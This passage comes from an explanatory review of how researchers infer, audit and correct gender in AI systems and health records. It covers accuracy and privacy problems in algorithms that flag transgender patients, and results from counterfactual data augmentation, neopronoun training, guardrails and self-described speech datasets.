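Dong and Wang concede that imputation fails transgender and nonbinary people but defend it as a way to measure sexism against women. These results weaken that defense, because here imputation fails many women as well. Dong and Wang are right to insist on a narrow definition for a specific population, though this rules out many of the worldwide studies for which researchers use these tools. Lockhart and colleagues suggest, among other principles, that researchers study only groups for which the software is accurate. That would make the published numbers more reliable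 but leave out the women the software already fails to identify.

### Transgender patients in health records

Medical researchers infer gender to find out whether transgender patients get worse care, a purpose for which Dong and Wang consider inference unsuited. Since hospitals often leave the gender identity field empty, researchers write rules that search the rest of the record for diagnosis codes, hormone prescriptions, operations and words such as "transgender" in doctors' notes. *When algorithms infer gender* reviews 20 such algorithms, of which 19 use only rules and one also uses a language model.

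Studies using these algorithms have found evidence of unmet need. One team found that transgender and nonbinary patients at a children's emergency department came back more often with acute psychiatric problems. In Sydney, transgender and gender-diverse emergency patients were more likely to be admitted, and 22.6 percent of discharge letters misgendered the patient or used a former name. The researchers could not have measured that failure in care without first identifying the patients.

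The algorithms' ability to find transgender patients is less certain than their published accuracy suggests. Eleven of the 20 studies checked only whether the patients they had flagged were transgender, and most relied on staff reading the same records to decide. Two compared their results with what patients had said about themselves. At a Boston clinic specialising in LGBTQ care, an algorithm found 87 percent of the transgender patients. Among 1.5 million American veterans, another found 34 percent, and only 48 percent of those it flagged had described themselves as transgender or gender-diverse. Some of the rest may have preferred not to say so on an official form.

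If 48 percent is right, the cisgender patients in the flagged group would make any difference in care look about half its true size, as miscoding could have done with the smoking rates at Rush. The errors are also systematic. A rule based on diagnosis codes finds people who have sought treatment and whose doctors recorded it, so a finding that half of them have a mental health condition may not hold for transgender people who avoid clinics. A study of prostate cancer in transgender women drew criticism on these grounds. Only 31.5 percent of the women it identified from insurance claims had a record of hormone therapy, compared with 71 percent in similar data, which suggests that many were not transgender women.

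Rules that flag patients whose sex and gender fields don't match perform worst. At one Boston hospital group, researchers read the charts of the patients they had flagged on that basis alone and found that all of them were cisgender. The Chicago hospital had similar trouble.

A list of transgender patients is also dangerous to the people on it. In a 2022 American survey, 24 percent of transgender respondents had not told their healthcare providers their gender. Some algorithms flag patients who take hormones and have only a vague diagnosis, such as an unspecified endocrine disorder, so they may expose people who kept their gender out of their records. The review cites laws against gender-affirming care and attempts to obtain transgender patients' records, and warns that the algorithms could be used for surveillance.

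A hospital could reduce the risk by running the algorithm on its own computers, publishing only totals and deleting the list. It could also leave out patients who chose "prefer not to disclose", as one research team did. But the algorithm's rules are published, so anyone who obtains the records can run it again.

### Asking, linking, or using no labels

The most direct alternative to inferring gender is to ask. In *Validation of a Methodology to Investigate Care Inequities for Transgender Patients*, Engstrom, Bellolio and colleagues (2025) used what patients at Mayo Clinic emergency departments had said about themselves on registration forms and questionnaires. They found 300 transgender or gender-diverse patients among those who had come in with abdominal pain, and matched them with cisgender patients of similar age and medical history so that later studies can compare how doctors treated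 their pain. Reviewers who read the charts disagreed with the computer's classification of one patient in 1,300. They often relied on the same fields, though, so the agreement mainly shows that the computer copied the answers correctly. The larger limitation is that only 25,527 of the 43,191 patients had given this information.

Researchers can't ask subjects their gender when they are dead or number in the millions. In *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018) wrote that self-identification is clearly the best method, but that large historical studies can't avoid inference. A year later, in a paper with two colleagues that Lockhart and colleagues quote, they concluded that a gender-inclusive analysis of publications can't use names or photographs as proxies for gender. Both claims can be true if some historical questions can't be answered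 in a gender-inclusive way.

Auditors can compromise by asking a sample of people their gender and using the answers to correct the inferred labels for everyone else. With 1,000 replies and an error rate of 5 percent, an auditor can estimate that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. But if the sample includes only 30 Chinese women and the software mislabels 43 percent of them, the margin is about 18 points, so the auditor has to recruit more people from the groups the software mislabels most often. For social media research, Keyes suggests relying on the pronouns and hashtags people use to describe themselves, which respects their own account of their gender but leaves out people who don't give one.

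Record linkage means looking up a person's gender in another database, and Dong and Wang prefer it to imputation where it is feasible. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* used names instead because personnel records, though they cover many researchers, can't be freely republished and don't connect consistently to lists of publications. Privacy rules also limit what government agencies can share. Linked fields may not mean the same thing either, as in the case of the Colorado man whose compensation claim failed over a mismatched sex entry.

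Some methods that don't use group labels train a model to reduce errors among the users it serves worst, in the hope that these include any disadvantaged group. But the users who appear worst served may simply be those whose data is labelled incorrectly, like the mislabelled chest X-rays, and training will then focus on fitting those errors. Dong and Wang consider fairness problems largely intractable without any demographic information or assumptions.

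An auditor without gender labels can still put an upper limit on a group's error rate, because the group can't account for more errors than the whole system makes. The limit is the overall error rate divided by the group's share of users. If a system is wrong for 2 percent of users and half of them are women, its error rate for women is between 0 and 4 percent. For a group that makes up a tenth of users, the limit is 20 percent. For transgender people, at 1 user in 200, it is 400 percent, so any error rate is possible.

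## Trials of data augmentation and new datasets

Auditors can use inferred labels to detect that a system treats women worse, but this doesn't change the system. Developers who want to change it usually start with its training data. They rewrite the data, repeat parts of it, generate more, record new people, or at least document what it contains.

### One sentence, four ways to swap it

For text, the best-known remedy is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of training examples with the gendered words changed. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes this method.

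1. Take a training sentence and its correct answer, for example which words refer to the same person.
2. Look up each word in a list of gendered pairs, such as he/she, father/mother and actor/actress.
3. Replace each listed word with its partner.
4. Add the changed sentence to the data with the same correct answer, and keep the original.

If *D* is a dataset of examples *x* with answers *y*, and *c* swaps the gender of the words in an example, the new dataset is *D* ∪ {(*c*(*x*), *y*) : (*x*, *y*) ∈ *D*}. Both versions of an example have the same answer, so relying on the gender of the words does not help a model in training.

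To swap the genders in the sentence "Mary told the engineer that he had left his coat with her", a program needs software that identifies each word's grammatical role, because "her" can become "him" or "his". Here it is an object and becomes "him". "Mary" is harder to swap, and researchers have handled names in several ways.

| Treatment of the name | The added copy |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | Mary told the engineer that she had left her coat with him. |
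| Keep every word that refers to a named person | Mary told the engineer that she had left her coat with her. |
| Replace it with a code | E1 told the engineer that she had left her coat with him. |
| Swap it too | Mark told the engineer that she had left her coat with him. |

Lu and colleagues left gendered words unchanged when they referred to a named person, so that Queen Elizabeth, for example, would not become a king. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, replaced names with codes. *It's All in the Name* (2019) also swaps names, using American government records to classify them as men's or women's. Like any name list, this can misclassify people, since names such as Leslie and Zhang Wei are used by both men and women.

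The word list matters too. Lu and colleagues' list pairs "governor" with "matron" and "tutors" with "governesses", so a sentence about a governor vetoing a bill would gain a copy in which a matron vetoes it. The copy would then contain the kind of stereotype it is meant to weaken.

*Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024), a survey, gives the example of "she has hot flashes because of menopause" becoming "he has hot flashes because of menopause", a swap that seems to produce nonsense. The second sentence is unusual but possible, because transgender men can go through menopause. A filter that deleted such copies as errors would remove some of the few sentences in the data that describe transgender men's bodies correctly.

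### Languages in which everything has to agree

Swapping words one at a time works acceptably in English because few English words mark gender. In Spanish, "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) becomes "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta" for a woman. Four words change, so a program that changes only the noun produces an ungrammatical sentence.

Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, built a program that changes the gender of a noun and keeps the sentence grammatical. It analyses the sentence's grammar, changes the noun, identifies the words that depend on it, and corrects their endings. On sentences that native speakers had converted by hand, it produced the right form for about 90 percent of the words in Spanish and 87 percent in Hebrew. However,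 it tended to change too few words, finding only about 74 percent of the gender changes needed in Spanish. It had trouble with "He is an engineer and a writer" because the grammar doesn't require the engineer and the writer to be the same person.

Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on a million Wikipedia sentences in each of four languages, with and without the added copies. For many nouns, they compared how likely the models were to begin a sentence with the masculine and feminine forms of phrases such as "the good engineer". The added copies reduced the imbalance by a factor of 2.5 on average, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. Simple swapping harmed the Spanish model, which rated the ungrammatical "El ingeniera bueno" as more likely than either correct phrase.

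### What the English trials found

In the text that Zhao and colleagues used to train coreference software, more than 80 percent of the people referred to as "he" or "she" were male, and a mention of a man was more than twice as likely to include a job title as a mention of a woman. They retrained a neural system on the original text plus a gender-swapped copy, and replaced its word vectors (the lists of numbers that represent words) with versions that other researchers had altered to remove gender associations. The scores below are out of 100 and come from WinoBias, their test for job stereotypes.

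| Test sentences | Pronoun fits the stereotype | Pronoun goes against it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the situation shows who is meant, before | 74.9 | 47.7 | 27.2 |
| Only the situation shows who is meant, after | 62.4 | 60.3 | 2.1 |
| Grammar shows who is meant, before | 88.6 | 77.3 | 11.3 |
| Grammar shows who is meant, after | 78.4 | 78.0 | 0.4 |

When only the situation showed who was meant, the gap closed and the average stayed at 61.3. The system's score rose on sentences about female engineers, for example, by about as much as it fell on sentences about male engineers. When grammar showed who was meant, the average fell from 82.9 to 78.2, and nearly all of the change was a loss on sentences that the system used to get right. The average had not fallen on the sentences that Zhao and colleagues used during development, so some of that loss may be due to chance. On ordinary text,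 the system's score fell from 67.2 to 66.5.

Swapping seems to have produced much of the improvement. On the development sentences, swapped text and coded names alone cut the largest gap from 26.6 to 5.9 points.

Lu and colleagues measured how much more strongly a system linked "he" than "she" to a job in sentences such as "The doctor ran because he was late". Averaged over the jobs, augmentation reduced the difference by 66 and 68 percent in two coreference systems, with no real loss of accuracy, and by 46 percent in a small language model. A cruder version that also swapped words referring to named people reduced it by 85 percent in the language model, probably because it left fewer sentences in their original form. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this version also had an advantage because their bias test uses the same swap as the remedy.

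Combining remedies did not always help. When Lu and colleagues augmented the data and also removed gender from the word vectors both before and after training, one system ended up favouring women about as much as it had originally favoured men, and its accuracy dropped by 3 points.

Although these systems are old, researchers were still publishing new versions of the method for language models in 2026, as in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*.

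### Why the swap keeps the binary

If a text contains 800 uses of "he", 200 of "she" and none of "xe", the augmented text contains 1,000 each of "he" and "she" and still none of "xe". Swapping only replaces each word with its partner in a list of pairs, and a second swap restores the original text, so repeated swapping cannot add a third category.

Swapping gendered words can make a third category rarer as a share of the data. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 sentences containing "he" or "she" and 10 in which "they" refers to one person. Singular "they" appears in about 1 percent of the sentences. Adding a swapped copy of each "he" or "she" sentence brings those to 2,000 and leaves the other 10 unchanged, so the share falls to about 0.5 percent.

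The method therefore suits a developer who wants a system to treat women and men alike, and it has worked for that. But every added copy presents a woman as the opposite of a man, so the developer, while trying to remove a bias, adds Keyes's first assumption, that gender is binary, to the data again.

### Adding "they", "hen" and "xe"

Data augmentation can also replace "he" and "she" with other pronouns. In English, singular "they" requires changes to verbs as well. *They, Them, Theirs* (2021) gives the example "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up", which becomes "Their dream is to be a firefighter when they grow up". *NL-Augmenter* (2021), a publicly available collection of tools for altering text, includes one that inserts neopronouns, because language software often mistakes them for names. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) adds sentences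 with singular "they" to the training text of grammar checkers.

Adding very little text to the training data can be enough for software to learn a new pronoun. Björklund and Devinney (2023) trained software to label parts of speech in Swedish, where "hen" is a gender-neutral pronoun. Once 2 percent of the training sentences contained "hen", the software labeled it as accurately as the older pronouns.

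In *Transforming Dutch*, Van Boven, Du and Nguyen (2024) tried the method on Dutch coreference. Their million-word collection contained no gender-neutral singular pronouns, and 79 percent of its third-person pronouns were masculine. They rewrote half of the training documents with "hen" and the other half with "die", the pronouns nonbinary Dutch speakers mostly use, and trained an existing system further on them. The table shows the percentage of pronouns that the system linked to at least one correct earlier mention of the person.

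| Pronoun | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| hij (he) | 88.4 | 90.5 |
| zij (she) | 86.7 | 90.6 |
| hen (neutral) | 75.9 | 90.2 |
| die (neutral) | 57.5 | 89.6 |

The system's general score on the original text fell by only about half a point. Training on just seven documents, three or four for each new pronoun, raised the score for "die" by 13 points and for "hen" by 6.

The gain did not carry over to pronouns missing from the added text. The score on six newer Dutch pronouns rose only from 47 to 53 percent. When van Boven and colleagues trained the system on each of those pronouns directly, 15 documents brought the average to 84.5 percent. So a developer has to add each new pronoun to the training data, but this takes few documents.

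Van Boven and colleagues acknowledge that this is less certain to help nonbinary people. They took magazines, press releases and encyclopedia articles about men and women, removed the names, and changed the pronouns. Nonbinary Dutch speakers also use new nouns, such as "brus" for a sibling, for which Dutch otherwise has no word. Most of the researchers were cisgender, and nonbinary people took no active part in the design. A fair test would use text by or about nonbinary people.

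### A gain for "xe" and a loss for "he"

English neopronouns are harder, partly because the tokenizer breaks words like "xem" into fragments. Ovalle and colleagues also tested a fix for this in *Tokenization Matters*. They replaced some of the pronouns in 462,345 Wikipedia biographies with forms of "xe" and retrained small language models on them. In some versions, they also gave each form of "xe" its own vocabulary entry, as "he" and "she" have.

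The models then read sentences that state a person's pronouns and chose the next pronoun. These are the percentages correct for the smallest model when a tenth of the data used "xe".

| Version | he | she | xe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 96.8 | 71.6 | 0.7 |
| Retrained on the rewritten biographies | 89.6 | 86.1 | 14.5 |
| The same, with own vocabulary entries for "xe" | 94.8 | 83.5 | 37.8 |
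| Own entries, retraining only the word vectors | 85.0 | 72.2 | 53.6 |

Adding text alone helped little here, unlike in Dutch, but it worked much better once the model could treat "xe" as a word. The last row has the best score for "xe", but the score for men who use "he" falls by nearly 12 points. Ovalle and colleagues consider that acceptable because the most disadvantaged group gains so much, and they leave the final decision about the trade-off to the people affected. The third row looks better for a general product, since "xe" gains 37 points and "she" gains 12, while "he" loses only 2.

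Rewriting biographies creates a problem that the scores don't measure. The biographies describe real people, nearly all of whom presumably use the pronoun that the program removed. A developer who keeps a person's name and inserts "xe" to teach the model the pronoun misgenders that person, though nobody outside the training process would normally read the text. The original English method made an exception for named people to prevent false statements of this kind.

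On the other hand, keeping the name may be useful. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) found that Claude 4 often changed a stated pronoun to fit the gender it associated with the person, and that nearly all the models compared tended to replace neopronouns with "he" or "she". Text in which a Mary is "xe" and a John is "she" would weaken that association.

### Leaving the training data alone

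Developers can also put examples in the prompt. Hossain and colleagues raised the accuracy of 2023 models on neopronouns from 7.7 to 64.7 percent by including 20 examples. This method needs no retraining, but the examples take up space in every request.

Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, worked instead on guardrails, which are rules that constrain what an application may produce. Their application summarises meetings, where a transcript often gives a speaker's name but not their gender. An English summary can use "they", but other languages may have no accepted neutral pronoun, or may mark gender on verbs and adjectives, so the team designed the rules for 42 languages and dialects with the help of people who know them. The guardrails reduced misgendering in the summaries in every language without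 lowering their quality.

The rule covers cases that pronoun swapping doesn't, where the input leaves out the person's gender. Under the rule, the system should not fill it in. The rule applies only in the application that includes it, so the underlying model still fills in gender elsewhere.

### Copied and generated images

Photographs have no pronouns to swap, so developers who have few images of a group often oversample, repeating those images during training. With 10,000 photographs of women, 10,000 of men and 200 of nonbinary people, repeating each of the last group 50 times makes the three groups equal in size. Wu and colleagues (2020) oversampled to train a face classifier after adding photographs of nonbinary people.

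Repeating an image 50 times has the same effect as counting a mistake on it 50 times. This gives the group more weight in training but adds no new faces, so the model may memorize the 200 photographs. If developers copy images before separating the training and test sets, the same photograph appears in both and the test score is too high.

A classifier trained on groups of equal size can also label too many people as members of a rare group. Suppose it correctly labels 80 percent of nonbinary people but also labels 5 percent of everyone else nonbinary. In a crowd of 10,000 that includes 50 nonbinary people, it would correctly label 40 of them and mislabel about 498 men and women. Only about 7 percent of the people it labelled nonbinary would actually be nonbinary.

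Synthetic images don't easily solve the shortage of photographs of nonbinary people, because a synthetic nonbinary face has to be modelled on something. If a developer types "a nonbinary person" into an image generator, the result depends on which pictures on the web had that word in their captions. Many of those pictures probably show people whose looks prompted a comment or who post about their gender, and probably few show a nonbinary person with a beard and a suit. If the developer blends a man's face with a woman's, the model learns that nonbinary means halfway between two sexes, which keeps the binary and adds a midpoint. The most defensible of the three options is to generate variations on photographs of nonbinary people who agreed to it, but this requires the real photographs that were missing, and can't show the model kinds of faces that are absent from them.

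Medical images differ because they show bodies, not appearances. Suppose a hospital has scans of 1,000 men and 20 women, and uses a generator to make 980 more scans of women. That could help if the generator learned the signs of a disease from the men's scans and female anatomy from the women's, and combined the two correctly. But everything it produces about how the disease differs in women still comes from 20 people. Such a method should be judged by its accuracy on real scans of women from another hospital.

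The difficulty is greater for transgender patients, because a generator trained on records marked M or F makes images of those two kinds. A transgender man who has taken testosterone for years and had chest surgery may resemble neither, and generating more of both won't add images of patients like him. If the source labels are wrong, as they often were in one chest X-ray collection, the synthetic images will repeat the errors.

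### Recording people who describe themselves

Asking people directly avoids most of this. Sheppard and colleagues audited six general speech collections that did ask, but most offered a fixed list of answers. Sheppard and colleagues compared these with two collections that researchers made for and with LGBTQ communities, where speakers wrote whatever they liked.

The Mid-Atlantic Gender Expansive Speech corpus, or MAGES, has 14 speakers who do not identify within the gender binary. A Palette of Transmasculine Voices has 20 masculine speakers, some of them cisgender. Several described themselves with combinations of "trans", "nonbinary" and "masculine" that a single-choice list could not record. Researchers recruited speakers for both datasets by word of mouth and on social media.

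These corpora have better labels and speakers who agreed to a purpose they understood, but they are small. Even if a speech recogniser worked well for all 14 MAGES speakers, it could still fail for up to about 19 percent of people like them, by the usual calculation for small test groups. Corpora of this size can reveal a serious failure but can't measure error rates well.

Terms of use also limit what developers can do with these collections. Meta's Casual Conversations has by far the most identifiably transgender and nonbinary speakers, about 80, but its licence allows developers only to test models on it. The Palette is for clinical use, such as voice coaching. Of the eight collections, those that permit training contain only 15 such speakers, 14 in MAGES and one in a collection of English accents from Edinburgh. A developer could therefore use Casual Conversations to discover that a product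 works badly for transgender people, but would have almost no data from these collections to improve it.

The restrictions are meant to keep speakers from being identified and their recordings from being misused. The Edinburgh collection has 122 speakers, and only one gave a gender other than man or woman. Anyone who knows a nonbinary participant with the right accent can find their recording, even if the file has no name. Removing the gender label would protect the speaker but would also hide them from researchers again. Someone could also use labelled recordings to imitate the speakers or to build software that guesses who is transgender. In interviews that Sheppard and colleagues cite, transgender and nonbinary users of voice assistants had little trust in the companies that make them.

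MAGES deals with this by controlling access. Researchers must meet the person who runs it and explain what they want to do before they receive the recordings. This slows research and lets one person decide which projects can use the data. Those drawbacks seem justified to protect 14 people who could be recognised by their voices, but a company that wants thousands of speakers would need a formal committee and would need to give speakers some say in its decisions.

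### Writing down what a dataset contains

Documentation takes the fewest resources of any remedy and is the only one that deals directly with a field nobody has defined. Sanchez and colleagues propose that speech researchers state in every paper whether the work concerns sex, gender or perceived gender, what the data leave out, how the demographic information was collected, and what the researchers assumed. If annotators guessed speakers' genders, the dataset's creators should call the labels "perceived gender."

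For the Chicago hospital with separate fields, a useful entry might read like this:

- *Meaning.* "Legal sex" is the letter on an insurance card or driver's licence. "Gender identity" is a separate entry that staff may skip.
- *Missing values.* The gender identity field is empty for 76 percent of patients.
- *Mix.* Of the 11,943 patients with an entry, 100 have data indicating that they are transgender or nonbinary.

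Each line supplies one kind of information missing from datasets described as "unspecified gender". A dataset with copied or synthetic images would also need a line giving the number of real people the images are based on, since "50 percent women" could otherwise describe a dataset whose images of women all come from 20 real women and an image generator.

Documentation has already helped auditors. Meta documented that it had left nonbinary speakers out of Fairspeech, so Sheppard and colleagues could tell that the dataset's count of zero nonbinary speakers was deliberate, whereas the meaning of the zero in Common Voice is unclear.

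It is harder to show that rules change what researchers write. Sanchez and colleagues found that the share of papers defining their terms began to rise in 2023, a year before they published their questions, so the questions can't have caused the rise. They present the questions as suggestions and did not test their effect. The blood-pressure study by Ma and colleagues followed published guidelines and still reported no separate results for women. A proper trial would compare papers from before and after one conference made such a statement compulsory, use a conference that made no change as a control, and count papers that report separate results as well as those that define their terms.

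### The remedies side by side

The remedies whose effects have been measured best mostly don't address unspecified gender. Swapping gendered words and adding pronouns change how often a model is trained on words whose meaning is already clear.

| Remedy | Which gap it addresses | Gain | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping "he" and "she" | None; it evens out two known groups | Largest stereotype gap fell from 27 to 2 points | Lower scores where the stereotype had helped; broken grammar in some languages; no third category |
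| Adding other pronouns | None; it supplies a category the text lacked | Dutch "die" rose from 57 to 90 percent, English "xe" from 1 to 54 percent | "He" fell from 97 to 85 percent in the version best for "xe"; wrong pronouns for real people |
| Prompt examples | None; the prompt states the pronouns | Neopronouns rose from 8 to 65 percent with 20 examples | Space in every request |
| Guardrails | A person's value is missing | Less misgendering in summaries in 42 languages | Protects one application at a time |
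| Oversampling and synthetic images | None; they rebalance labelled groups | More weight for a scarce group in training | No new people; can turn an identity into a "look" |
| Self-described datasets | The field's meaning, and some missing values | Accurate labels, but for very few speakers | Risk of identification; slow collection; limits on use |
| Documentation | The field's meaning and the unreported mix | Shows whether a zero is a decision or a gap; effect on reporting untested | Extra work; can stand in for separate results |
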